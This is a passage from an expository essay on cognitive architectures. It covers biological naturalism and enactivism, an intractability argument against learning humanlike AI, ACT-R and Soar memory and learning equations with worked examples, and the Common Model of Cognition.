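Enactive theorists go further than van Gelder and Port by tying cognition to being alive. A bacterium must keep rebuilding its membrane and enzymes or it dies, and on their view this is why sugar matters to it. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it will last just as long if the room stays cold. A theory of the shopper that covers only her memory and arithmetic therefore leaves out why she is buying food.

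The neuroscientist Anil Seth has given the most discussed recent version of this idea, although his subject is consciousness rather than thought. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his view of the function of consciousness as regulating a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

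Seth argues against computational functionalism and for biological naturalism. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, computational functionalism holds that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, while biological naturalism holds that consciousness may require properties of life. Someone could reject functionalism without accepting biological naturalism, for example by holding that consciousness requires the right computation in a certain kind of hardware, living or not. Seth thinks that if functionalism is false, conscious digital AI is very probably ruled out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that functionalists can also doubt that digital machines could be conscious, if they think conventional chips cannot carry out the right kind of computation.

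An obvious reply is that training grows a network too, and that data centres consume energy much as organisms do. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) answers that training adjusts numbers on unchanging hardware to meet a target someone else chose, whereas an embryo builds its own body. This difference is real, but showing that consciousness depends on it requires a further argument.

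Seth's article appeared with replies from other researchers, and even sympathetic ones disagree about which features of living things matter for consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth probably relies too heavily on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs and correcting the errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, engineers could in principle build machines with those properties. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. There is no agreed test to settle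 these disagreements, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) calls for shared standards of evidence.

Seth's argument has fewer consequences for cognition than for consciousness. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and doubts that what a system can do is evidence of what, if anything, it experiences. His view therefore allows for a machine that remembers, plans and adds as people do but feels nothing. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes another kind of biological naturalism, which holds that computers cannot reach a crucial level of functional or behavioural sophistication because they lack something it requires, such as a metabolism. Since this is partly a claim about what machines can do, their performance could refute it, whereas it could not refute a claim only about experience.

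A weaker form of the enactive claim is that the body affects how people think. If hunger makes a shopper careless with her arithmetic, a theory of her cognitive architecture has to include a signal from her stomach. A programmer could add such a signal to a model without making the model any more alive.

### Learning a humanlike system from data

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dispute the modelling claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that human behaviour comes from complex systems that no model we could generate, with or without computers, will capture. People act in settings that are open-ended and non-ergodic, they say, meaning that long-run averages from the past are not a reliable guide to the future. They also discount the rising scores of AI systems on standard tests, because some of the tests are faulty and some of the questions appear in the training data.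 Flawed tests weaken the case that general AI is possible, but they don't show that it is impossible. The weather is a complex system too, and nobody can forecast a particular afternoon a year ahead, yet weather models are useful for several days and climate models reproduce the seasons. Similarly, a cognitive architecture aims to reproduce general patterns, such as the power law of practice, and doesn't have to predict what the shopper will say on a given day.

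van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that cognition is computation. They claim to prove that even so, nobody could in practice produce a humanlike system by machine learning from human data. Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She observes pairs consisting of a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* binary digits, and something a person did in it. A probability distribution, *D*, determines which pairs turn up. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is humanlike in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

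Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so *A* has to beat chance by a margin *ε*(*n*). This margin can be tiny if it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d*. For example, if situations are 100 digits long, one of two possible behaviours is humanlike and the margin is 1/*n*², then *A* only has to be right 50.01% of the time. Ingenia needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program.

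The other assumptions are just as generous. Her data contain no errors or sampling bias, she can use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. Even under these assumptions, the problem is intractable, meaning the resources it requires grow so fast with *n* that no realistic amount would be enough for situations of real-world complexity. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on the actual difficulty.

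The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that determining which case holds is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, the first case would almost certainly hold, and otherwise the second. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so it can't exist.

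Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", whose apparent likeness to people will break down under rigorous testing. They extend this to models of single capacities such as language or reasoning, because these capacities also deal with an unlimited range of situations. They still support computational theories of the mind, but reject "makeism", the belief that building a mind is a way to explain it.

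The weak point of the proof is how it defines *D*. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but any distribution that a fast program can sample from in the proof. Some of these are infeasible to learn, such as one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether a fast method could learn the human one. Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would make Ingenia's task intractable even if she only had to say whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivially easy.

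Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For instance, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also have *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others, and a method with the right ones can learn quickly where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy adds that van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task harder in one respect, by letting *D* be arbitrary, but easier in others, so their result is not a lower bound.

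One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases, but Guerzhoy replies that this isn't obvious, because people's working memory is limited. They would often need pen and paper, and including their written steps in the data might make the learning problem easier. He doesn't claim to have shown that a humanlike system is learnable. But children learn a great deal from a limited sample of other people's behaviour, presumably because their architecture gives them suitable inductive biases, and the proof does not rule out a machine with similar biases.

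Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeats the objection and adds a more speculative one. The proof depends on standard but unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). He argues that because a physical process on Earth produced people, anyone who thinks no tractable process could do so must either abandon P ≠ NP or believe that something exponentially unlikely happened. This second objection does little to weaken van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because evolution did not produce people by learning from records of human behaviour. The objection about *D* is enough to show that the theorem fails as a proof about human cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that the likeness will break down under rigorous testing doesn't depend on the theorem, and researchers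 can check it one system at a time.

### Which objections would rule out a common framework

A common framework would be incoherent if people had no structure of the kind it describes, or if only living things could have that structure. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would imply that people have no such structure, because a theory of the human architecture is a model of human behaviour. An extreme version of van Gelder's argument would imply the same, because it holds that thinking has no parts or steps stable enough to name, although people and machines might still share a continuous dynamics. The strong enactive claim, that cognition consists in a living body maintaining itself, would imply that only living things could have the structure. But that claim is partly a decision about how to use the word "cognition". A researcher who found the same timings and slips in a person and a machine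 would still have found something they share, whether or not she called it cognition.

If Searle's and Seth's arguments are right, they limit what a common framework could explain. A machine could then match the shopper in every memory, operation and mistake without understanding the bill or caring how much it came to. Even if the theorem behind the intractability argument did apply to human behaviour, it would only be a reason to doubt that training has given any particular AI system a humanlike architecture. It would not make a common framework incoherent or limit what one could explain.

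## ACT-R and Soar as models of human performance

For decades, psychologists have tested how closely cognitive architectures match people. They keep the architecture's program the same from task to task and add the knowledge a person would bring to each one, such as the experimenter's instructions. They call the program and knowledge together a *model*, and compare its timings, errors and learning curve with those of people doing the same task. If the same program, given different knowledge, matches people on many tasks, they count that as evidence for the architecture.

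A program's success is not automatically evidence for the architecture it is built on. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) points out that programs built on an architecture often show only some of the abilities its designers claim for it, and sometimes have features the architecture lacks.

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes ACT-R and Soar as the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. ACT-R's developers mainly want to model people and Soar's mainly want to build general AI agents, but each group also does some work toward the other's goal.

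### How ACT-R works

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell et al., 2004) describes ACT-R (adaptive control of thought–rational) as a set of modules that each handle one kind of information. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module controls the hands, a declarative module retrieves facts, and a goal module keeps track of what the person is trying to do. Each module puts its results in a buffer, which can hold only one *chunk*, a unit of knowledge such as "seven and eight make fifteen". The buffers make up ACT-R's working memory. Its procedural memory consists of condition-action rules that respond only to what is in the buffers. On each cycle, which takes about 50 ms, one rule fires and either changes a buffer or gives a module something to do.

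Suppose the shopper is adding £27 and £48 and has reached the seven and the eight. The goal buffer holds a chunk for that column. A rule for adding two digits fires and requests their sum from declarative memory. Once "seven and eight make fifteen" is in the retrieval buffer, another rule records the five and notes the one to carry. Together the two rules take about 100 ms, and the retrieval takes the rest of the time. The declarative module can search many memories at once, just as the visual module can process a whole scene, but it returns only one fact at a time, and only one rule fires at a time.

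### Remembering a price

The time a retrieval takes depends on the chunk's *activation*, a number that rises whenever the person uses the fact and falls in between. If nothing in the current context is adding to it, activation equals the chunk's base level,

*B* = ln(Σ *t*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>−*d*</sup>).

Here *t*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of seconds since the *j*th use, the sum covers all past uses, and *d* is the rate of decay, which modellers normally leave at 0.5. The retrieval time is

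*T* = *F* · *e*<sup>−*A*</sup>,

where *A* is the chunk's total activation and *F* is a scaling constant in seconds.

Say the shopper checked the price of coffee 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, and *F* is 1 second. With *d* = 0.5, the three uses contribute 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032, which add up to 0.448. The logarithm of this sum, *B*, is about −0.80, so she needs about 2.2 seconds to recall the price. If she also checked it 1 second ago, that use adds 1 to the sum, making it 1.448. *B* rises to about 0.37, and she recalls the price in about 0.7 seconds. After another 100 seconds without using it, she would need about 3.4 seconds.

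She may also fail to recall it at all. A retrieval succeeds only if the activation is above a threshold, and because activation fluctuates at random, the theory gives a probability of success:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*A* − *τ*)/*s*</sup>).

Here *τ* is the threshold and *s* is the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. With a threshold of −1, the shopper's chance of recalling the price is 62% before the extra check, 97% just after it and 37% a hundred seconds later.

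The base-level equation has some support beyond its fit to memory experiments. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how well an item's past occurrences predict that someone will need it again, and found that the equation tracks the logarithm of the odds that it will be needed. A memory that follows the equation therefore keeps facts available roughly in proportion to how likely they are to be useful, which is what "rational" refers to in ACT-R's name. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains the idea that if evolution has adapted people well to their environment, their basic memory processes should be close to optimal, which rules out many mechanisms a theorist might otherwise consider.

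### The fan effect

Context matters because whatever the person is thinking about makes related facts easier to retrieve. In full,

*A* = *B* + Σ *W*<sub>*j*</sub>*S*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *W*<sub>*j*</sub> is the attention given to the *j*th item in the current goal and *S*<sub>*j*</sub> is the strength of its association with the fact. ACT-R sets this strength to *S* − ln(*f*<sub>*j*</sub>), where *S* is a constant and *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of facts the person knows about the item, called its *fan*. Each new fact about a concept therefore weakens the concept's association with all the others. This is meant to explain the *fan effect*, the finding that people recognise a fact about a concept more slowly the more facts they know about it.

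In Peter Pirolli and Anderson's 1985 experiment, participants learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and each place had either one or three associated facts, and participants practised recognising the same sentences for ten days. They recognised sentences more slowly when the person and place had three facts each. Practice reduced this difference but did not remove it. By the end, participants recognised the three-fact sentences faster than they had recognised the one-fact sentences at the start.

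To derive ACT-R's predictions, Anderson and colleagues divided attention equally among the three main words (*hippie*, *in* and *park*) and approximated the base level after *n* presentations as 0.5 ln *n*. Substituting these into the retrieval equation gives

recognition time = *I* + *k*(*f*<sub>person</sub> × *f*<sub>place</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>/√*n*,

where *I* is the time taken to read the sentence and press a key, and *k* is a constant proportional to *F*. Going from one fact each to three facts each multiplies the retrieval part by the cube root of nine, about 2.1, however much the person has practised. Quadrupling the practice halves it, as the power law of practice would predict with an exponent of one half.

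Anderson and colleagues estimated only two numbers from these data, 597 ms for *I* and 890 ms for *F*. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.986. Changing *I* or *F* shifts or stretches the predicted curve but does not affect the correlation, so the correlation tests the shape of the curve, which the theory had already fixed.

### Choosing and learning rules

When several rules match the buffers, ACT-R fires the one with the highest *utility*, a running estimate of how well the rule pays off. Current versions update it by the equation

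*U*<sub>new</sub> = *U*<sub>old</sub> + *α*(*R* − *U*<sub>old</sub>).

*U*<sub>old</sub> and *U*<sub>new</sub> are the rule's utility before and after the update, *R* is the reward credited to it, and *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.2, a reward of 10 raises a rule's utility from 5 to 6, and a second reward of 10 raises it to 6.8. Utilities also fluctuate at random, so the model sometimes selects a slightly worse rule.

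This noise lets models reproduce some human mistakes. In a 1964 experiment by Friedman and colleagues, participants guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one of them lit 90% of the time. The best policy is to guess that button every time, but in tasks like this people tend to choose each option about as often as it succeeds. Anderson and colleagues' model of the experiment used an older formula, in which utility depended on a rule's estimated chance of success and its cost. With enough practice, the model would guess the likelier button 86% of the time. It would then be right on about 79% of trials, compared with 90% if it always guessed that button.

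ACT-R also learns new rules by merging two that fire in succession, which its developers call *production compilation*. For example, a model that has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla" at first needs one rule to request the answer from memory and another to type it. ACT-R merges these into a single rule that types "7" as soon as "vanilla" appears. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so it replaces the original two only after ACT-R has created it many times.

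### Two tasks at once, and a radar screen

ACT-R can explain how people do two tasks at once with almost no slowdown, even though it lets only one rule fire at a time. Eric Schumacher and colleagues demonstrated this ability in 1997. After practising each task separately, their participants took an average of 445 ms to say whether a tone was low, middle or high, and 279 ms to press a key showing where something had appeared on a screen. When they did both together, the averages were 456 ms and 283 ms. In Michael Byrne and Anderson's ACT-R model, the two tasks rarely compete because detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the rule for the key press has usually fired before the tone task needs one.

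The ACT-R model predicts that if both tasks need a rule at the same moment, one has to wait up to 50 ms. Later experiments by Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues found some interference even after extensive practice. They thought the delay at the worst timing was most likely 20 to 40 ms, though it could have been 50 ms. Anderson and colleagues concede that ACT-R may also need direct connections between modules that bypass the rules. If these were added, finding no interference at all would no longer count against ACT-R, so the experiment would be a weaker test of it.

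Anderson and colleagues also modelled a much more complicated task, which simulated a naval radar operator's work. Sixteen participants had to pick out aircraft on a screen, look up information about them and identify them with function keys whose meanings kept changing. Over 20 six-minute sessions in two days, they improved from 12.1 to 30.4 correct identifications out of 32. The model received the participants' instructions in a simplified format, along with general rules for following any instructions, and compiled its own rules for the task as it practised. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two numbers from the data: the retrieval threshold and the time the model needed to interpret a term on the screen, which was 200 ms.

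At first the model took 1.738 seconds between the last two keystrokes of an identification, because it had to retrieve the next instruction, try unsuccessfully to retrieve the location of the "save" command, and then search the menu for it. By the end it took 0.300 seconds, the time a finger needs to return and strike another key. The participants' times fell in a similar way. The model improved less when the modellers switched off either compilation or the memory for screen locations, so its match with the participants depended on both.

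The model's eye movements matched people's less well. Just over half of the participants' eye movements went to places with no useful information or off the screen, while none of the model's did. The modellers therefore compared only how the participants and the model divided their time among the three useful regions of the screen, and found a mostly good match.

### How Soar works

Soar represents the current situation as a *state* in working memory and changes it by applying *operators*. An operator can be a mental step, such as adding two numbers, or an action, such as driving a robot forward. Rules propose operators, evaluate them and carry out the one selected. Many rules can fire in parallel, but Soar selects only one operator at a time. The rules that evaluate operators create *preferences*, such as "A is better than B", "A is best" or "reject C", which a fixed decision procedure uses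 to select an operator.

If the decision procedure cannot choose an operator, or no rule can carry out the one it has selected, Soar reaches an *impasse*. It then creates a *substate*, a temporary workspace in which it can select and apply other operators to solve the problem. Laird gives the example of a robot in a hall with doors to a study and a dining room. Its goal is to reach the kitchen, and it must choose which room to enter next.

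1. Rules propose two operators, *enter the study* and *enter the dining room*. No rule prefers either, so they tie and Soar creates a substate.
2. In the substate, the robot uses its map to imagine the result of each move. The study has no other door, but the dining room has a door to the kitchen.
3. The robot marks *enter the dining room* as best in the original state. This breaks the tie, so Soar removes the substate and the robot sets off.
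4. Soar also works backwards through the reasoning to find which facts about the original state the result depended on. It makes these the conditions of a new rule: if the goal is to reach a certain room, and an operator leads to a room with a door to it, that operator is best.

Soar's developers call the last step *chunking*. The new rule omits the study because the conclusion about the dining room did not depend on it. The next time the robot faces a similar choice, the rule fires as soon as Soar has proposed the operators, so there is no tie. In Soar models of people, each operator takes about 50 ms, so if the look-ahead needed eight operators, a person should make the second decision about 400 ms faster.

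Chunking produces a usable rule after only one experience, but people do not seem to learn quite this quickly. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that researchers who wanted to match human procedural learning closely had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. ACT-R's compilation already works this way. The need to modify Soar is evidence that the standard version learns differently from people.

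Fast learning is useful to engineers, though. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes a Soar agent that learns from instruction. If it cannot carry out an operator directly, it reaches an impasse, works through simpler operators in a substate, and learns rules that summarise what it did. An operator for moving a block might break down into picking the block up and putting it down, and then into movements of an arm and gripper. The ACT-R radar model learns in much the same way, slowly following instructions and turning them into rules. Psychologists can use this kind of mechanism to predict how people's keystrokes speed up, and engineers use it so that a robot does not have to repeat the same problem-solving.

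### Where the designs differ

| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers that hold one chunk each | A network of any size |
| Unit of action | One rule | One operator, with separate rules to propose, evaluate and apply it |
| When no action can be chosen | No automatic response | Impasse and substate |
| Source of new rules | Pairs of rules that fire in succession | The reasoning in a substate that led to a result |
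| Declarative memory | One store | Separate stores for facts and experiences |

Laird thinks working memory is perhaps the most fundamental difference. An ACT-R model that runs out of room in its buffers has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later, when they may have decayed. It can lose the carried one, as the shopper sometimes does. A Soar model can keep the carried one in working memory for as long as it needs it. Laird says this makes it easier to build complex agents but less likely that Soar will reproduce the limits of human short-term memory. But Soar has a built-in way to reason about what to do when it is stuck, which ACT-R's developers have done relatively little work on.

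One could combine Soar's operators with a working memory as small as ACT-R's, and perhaps add a buffer for a single substate. Laird leaves open whether such a system could still do everything Soar does and would stay within human limits.

### How much a good fit proves

A model can match people's times closely without having the structure of a human mind. *How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues that a good fit alone is uninformative. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether the data are precise enough to rule those results out, and how likely those results were beforehand. Roberts and Pashler knew of no psychological theory that had been supported mainly by good fits and then led to demonstrable progress. Critics proposed six examples, three from psychology and three from other fields. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*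 answered that the three from other fields, which included Kepler's work, had made clear what data would contradict them, and it found various flaws in the three from psychology.

Noise makes matters worse. Pitt and Myung (2002) point out in *When a good fit can be bad* that people's performance varies from one occasion to the next, so the model that fits best isn't necessarily the closest to the truth. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten measurements, but because it also fits their random variation, it will often predict the next ten badly.

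The fan experiment does fairly well by Roberts and Pashler's standard. After ten days, people might have recognised each sentence as a familiar whole, and then the number of facts would have stopped mattering. ACT-R's formula could not have fitted that result, because it keeps the ratio between the retrieval times constant. However, ACT-R did not predict that more facts slow people down, since Anderson had reported this fan effect in 1974 and the equations were designed to explain it. The high correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because predictions that were all half a second too slow would correlate with the data just as well.

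Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that most tests of psychological models, including their own fan and button studies, are "postdiction", in which the modellers estimate parameters from the data they are trying to explain. Their answer is to fix as many parameters as possible in advance. They keep *d* at 0.5 and the cycle at 50 ms, and take the times for hand movements from a different architecture, EPIC. The threshold *τ* and the constant *F* have varied a lot between models, but Anderson and colleagues found that they are related by approximately *F* = 0.35*e*<sup>*τ*</sup>, so estimating one gives the other. (The coffee example ignores this to keep the arithmetic simple.)

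Even when the numerical parameters are fixed, the modeller still chooses what knowledge to give the model. An ACT-R modeller could write rules that count on from the larger number, write rules that count on from the first number, or store every sum as a fact. If the rules for counting on from the larger number matched Groen and Parkman's first graders, the match would be evidence about how children add, but much weaker evidence for ACT-R, which could have accommodated either alternative by changing the rules. Anderson and colleagues accept this point and describe a model's structure as a kind of parameter that modellers don't usually count.

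The radar model is their best reply, since it built its own rules from instructions. But the modellers still translated the instructions, decided which skills participants already had, and assumed that nobody forgot an instruction. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes a way for a language model to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. This could reduce the modeller's influence, but someone would still have to check whether people use the same rules.

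### Different representations, same behaviour

Long before he developed ACT-R, Anderson (1978) raised a deeper problem in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store what they see as something like a picture or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson argued that a claim about how the mind represents something can't be tested unless it also specifies the processes that use the representation, because a suitable change to the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

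The idea can be expressed with the mapping condition. Suppose one theory represents a situation as *x* and changes it by a process *p*. A rival theory represents the same situation as *y* = *h*(*x*), where *h* is a translation that can be reversed. We can give the rival the process

*p*\*(*y*) = *h*(*p*(*h*<sup>−1</sup>(*y*))),

which translates *y* back into *x*, applies the first theory's process and translates the result. The two theories then go through corresponding states and predict the same behaviour. For instance, people take longer to recognise a letter the further it is tilted. This could be because they turn a mental picture through all the angles in between, but it could also be because they store the tilt as a number and reduce it by a few degrees at a time.

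Anderson concluded that, "barring decisive physiological data", psychologists could not determine whether a representation is pictorial or propositional. He allowed that criteria such as simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, for example between one general code and separate codes for pictures and words.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. He denied that a reversible translation always connects the states of rival theories. For example, if a mental picture loses fine detail, no translation can recover from it a list of statements that included that detail. He also argued that a propositional theory doesn't deserve equal credence just because it can account for data that support an image theory. Different representations, he argued, can produce qualitatively different performance.

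Anderson's argument is most convincing when each theory covers only one task. Mimicking a theory may require translating back and forth at every step, which would normally take time. The rival theory's designer could avoid the delay by making the whole process a single basic operation. In an architecture, however, that operation would also be available for every other task and would change the predictions there. Mimicry is therefore much harder when one set of operations must work for memory, arithmetic and radar screens.

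ACT-R and Soar partly illustrate how architectures can be hard, but not impossible, to tell apart by studying human behaviour. Laird reports that there is no consensus on whether the basic unit of deliberate action is a single rule, as in ACT-R, or an operator made up of several rules, as in Soar. This unit takes about 50 ms in both architectures, so the timing of a well-practised step cannot distinguish them. Better tests would use problems that people don't immediately know how to solve, or that involve more intermediate results than ACT-R's buffers can hold. Anderson had allowed that physiological data might settle such questions, and he and his colleagues have sought it by assigning ACT-R's modules to brain regions and comparing the modules' activity with brain scans.

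## The Common Model of Cognition and whether language-model agents fit it

In 2013 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on integrated cognition, with organisers from cognitive science, robotics and several branches of AI. In the closing session a speaker summarised the state of the field, and the researchers present agreed with it. Their agreement startled them, according to *2017 Symposium*, the web page of a follow-up meeting, because competing approaches in the field had historically differed starkly.

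In their 2017 *AI Magazine* paper, *A Standard Model of the Mind*, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom tried to write down what researchers agreed on. Laird leads the development of Soar, Lebiere helped develop ACT-R, and Rosenbloom worked on Soar before starting a newer architecture called Sigma. They took the name from physics, where the Standard Model of particles has known gaps but gives researchers a shared reference point to extend or challenge. Researchers now call the theory the Common Model of Cognition. It is more abstract than ACT-R or Soar and can't be run as a program. When it omits something, such as emotion, researchers usually have not yet agreed on how to include it.

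### Five components and sixteen assumptions

The five components are perception, motor control, working memory, declarative memory and procedural memory. Suppose the shopper looks at a price tag. Her perception module puts a structure representing "£48" into its buffer in working memory. Procedural memory, which has access to the whole of working memory, selects one action suited to the situation, such as a request for the sum of seven and eight. Declarative memory, which has access only to its own buffer, finds the fact and puts it in that buffer. Procedural memory selects further actions on later cycles, until one of them triggers the motor module and she says the total aloud. In people each cycle takes about 50 ms, so a sum that takes the shopper a second allows at most about twenty selections.

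Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom state the theory as sixteen assumptions in four groups.

| Group | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Structure and processing | The architecture supports bounded rationality, not optimal behaviour. It has a few modules, none specific to one task. Processing is parallel within and across modules. Each cycle selects one action. Complex behaviour comes from a series of cycles, without a separate planning module. |
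| Memory and content | Long-term memories hold symbol structures with numbers attached. Modules communicate through working memory. Procedural memory controls behaviour through rule-like conditions and actions. Declarative memory supplies facts. |
| Learning | The system can learn everything in its long-term memories. It learns little by little as it acts. It learns skills by reinforcement and by combining steps. It learns facts and adjusts the numbers attached to them. More complex learning combines these simpler kinds. |
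| Perception and motor control | Perception puts symbol structures into buffers, within limits set by attention. Motor control turns structures in its buffers into external actions. |

Bounded rationality means doing well enough with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The attached numbers, or *metadata*, include ACT-R's activations and utilities. The assumption about planning is stricter than it looks. If the shopper plans a route round the shop, she has to imagine one step after another, using the same cycle and memories she uses for adding.

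A table in the paper scores the 1993 and 2016 versions of ACT-R and Soar against these assumptions. In 1993 Soar had only one long-term memory, which held rules, and chunking was its only way of learning. ACT-R had facts as well as rules, but no perceptual or motor modules. By 2016 Soar had gained memories for facts and experiences and a form of reinforcement learning, ACT-R had gained modules for vision and hand movements, and both matched the consensus closely. Sigma, which the table scores only for 2016, agreed with most of the assumptions but only partly with some. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains that Sigma does its symbolic, probabilistic and decision-making computations in one kind of mathematical network, called a factor graph. Sigma can therefore use a single mechanism for functions that the Common Model divides among separate ones.

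### What counts as a humanlike mind

Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom limit their claim to *humanlike minds*, whose structures and processes are substantially similar to those of human cognition. The category includes people and any machine that resembles them closely enough, whether or not its builders intended the resemblance. When a system conflicts with the model, they say researchers can either revise the model or conclude that the system isn't humanlike enough for the model to apply.

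If researchers could choose freely between these responses, no machine could count against the model. A robot might select three actions at once and keep its facts and skills in a single store, but otherwise behave exactly like a person. A defender of the model could say that the robot's structure makes it unlike a human mind. The claim that all humanlike minds fit the model would then be true by definition.

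The model can be tested as a theory of the human mind, because nobody can dismiss people as insufficiently humanlike. If an experiment showed that people regularly select two unrelated actions in the same 50 ms, the model would have to change. The circularity therefore affects only its extension to machines. To avoid it, researchers would have to judge whether a machine is humanlike from evidence other than its structure, preferably before they examined the structure. They might require its speed to improve with practice by a power law, its forgetting to follow a human curve, and two tasks to interfere with each other whenever they would in a person. A machine that passed these tests but selected three actions at once would be a counterexample.

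*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer definition. An architecture is humanlike if it models human cognition, or if the cognition it produces is similar enough for researchers to model it in a comparable way "at a suitable level of abstraction". This helps a little, but researchers can still choose a level at which an awkward case fits.

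EPIC, the architecture that supplied ACT-R's hand-movement times, appears to conflict with the Common Model's assumption of one action per cycle, because its rules can fire in parallel. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (West, Eckler and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no conflict, since rules that fire together are in effect one larger rule. By that reasoning, any number of simultaneous actions could count as one, and the assumption would exclude nothing. It needs a definition of a single action that doesn't depend on which actions occur together.

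Rosenbloom and colleagues also describe the model as a list of features a humanlike architecture must have, but they don't claim that these features are enough. An AI system could satisfy all sixteen assumptions and still lack something a humanlike mind needs.

### How much the agreement proves

Agreement among architectures is good evidence only if their designers reached it independently. Suppose a designer would include a separate store of facts with probability 0.8 if people have one, and 0.4 if they don't. One architecture with such a store doubles the odds that people have one. Three designed independently would multiply the odds by eight, but if the second and third designers copied the first, the odds would only double.

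ACT-R, Soar and Sigma are much closer to the second situation. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom chose these three from hundreds of cognitive architectures because they knew them best, and Rosenbloom helped design two of them. All three architectures also owe something to Newell, who popularised condition-action rules in AI as a way to describe human problem solving. Their agreement that procedural memory contains something like rules is therefore weak evidence about people.

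The changes between 1993 and 2016 are somewhat better evidence. ACT-R's and Soar's developers had different aims, yet each group added what the other already had. If a separate memory for facts helps both to explain experiments and to control a robot, that is a reason to think it serves a function in a mind. But the two groups read each other's papers. For example, later versions of Soar assign activations to items in working memory, and these behave much like ACT-R's, which could be convergence or borrowing.

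*ICARUS' Implications for the Standard Model of Mind*, Choi's paper from the 2017 symposium, compared the model with a fourth architecture. It found that ICARUS, an architecture for intelligent agents, agreed with most of the model's assumptions. However, most versions of ICARUS have no declarative memory for facts, and the main version has no reinforcement learning. ICARUS also keeps beliefs, goals and intentions in separate short-term memories, and it draws conclusions about its surroundings on a faster cycle than it acts on. Choi adds that a missing feature doesn't mean that the theory behind ICARUS rejects it. This is fair, but it also means that such gaps can't refute the Common Model. By Choi's own account, ICARUS belongs to the same theoretical family, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated architecture would be. Researchers have since tested the model's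 layout against brain scans, which are a more independent source of evidence.

### Missing consciousness and a missing proof

In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord first object that the model doesn't mention consciousness. People are conscious of some of what their minds process but not the rest, and nothing in the model corresponds to this difference. The most likely place for consciousness in the model is working memory. According to global workspace theory, a popular view, information is conscious when it is available throughout the mind, and the model's working memory makes its contents available to every module.

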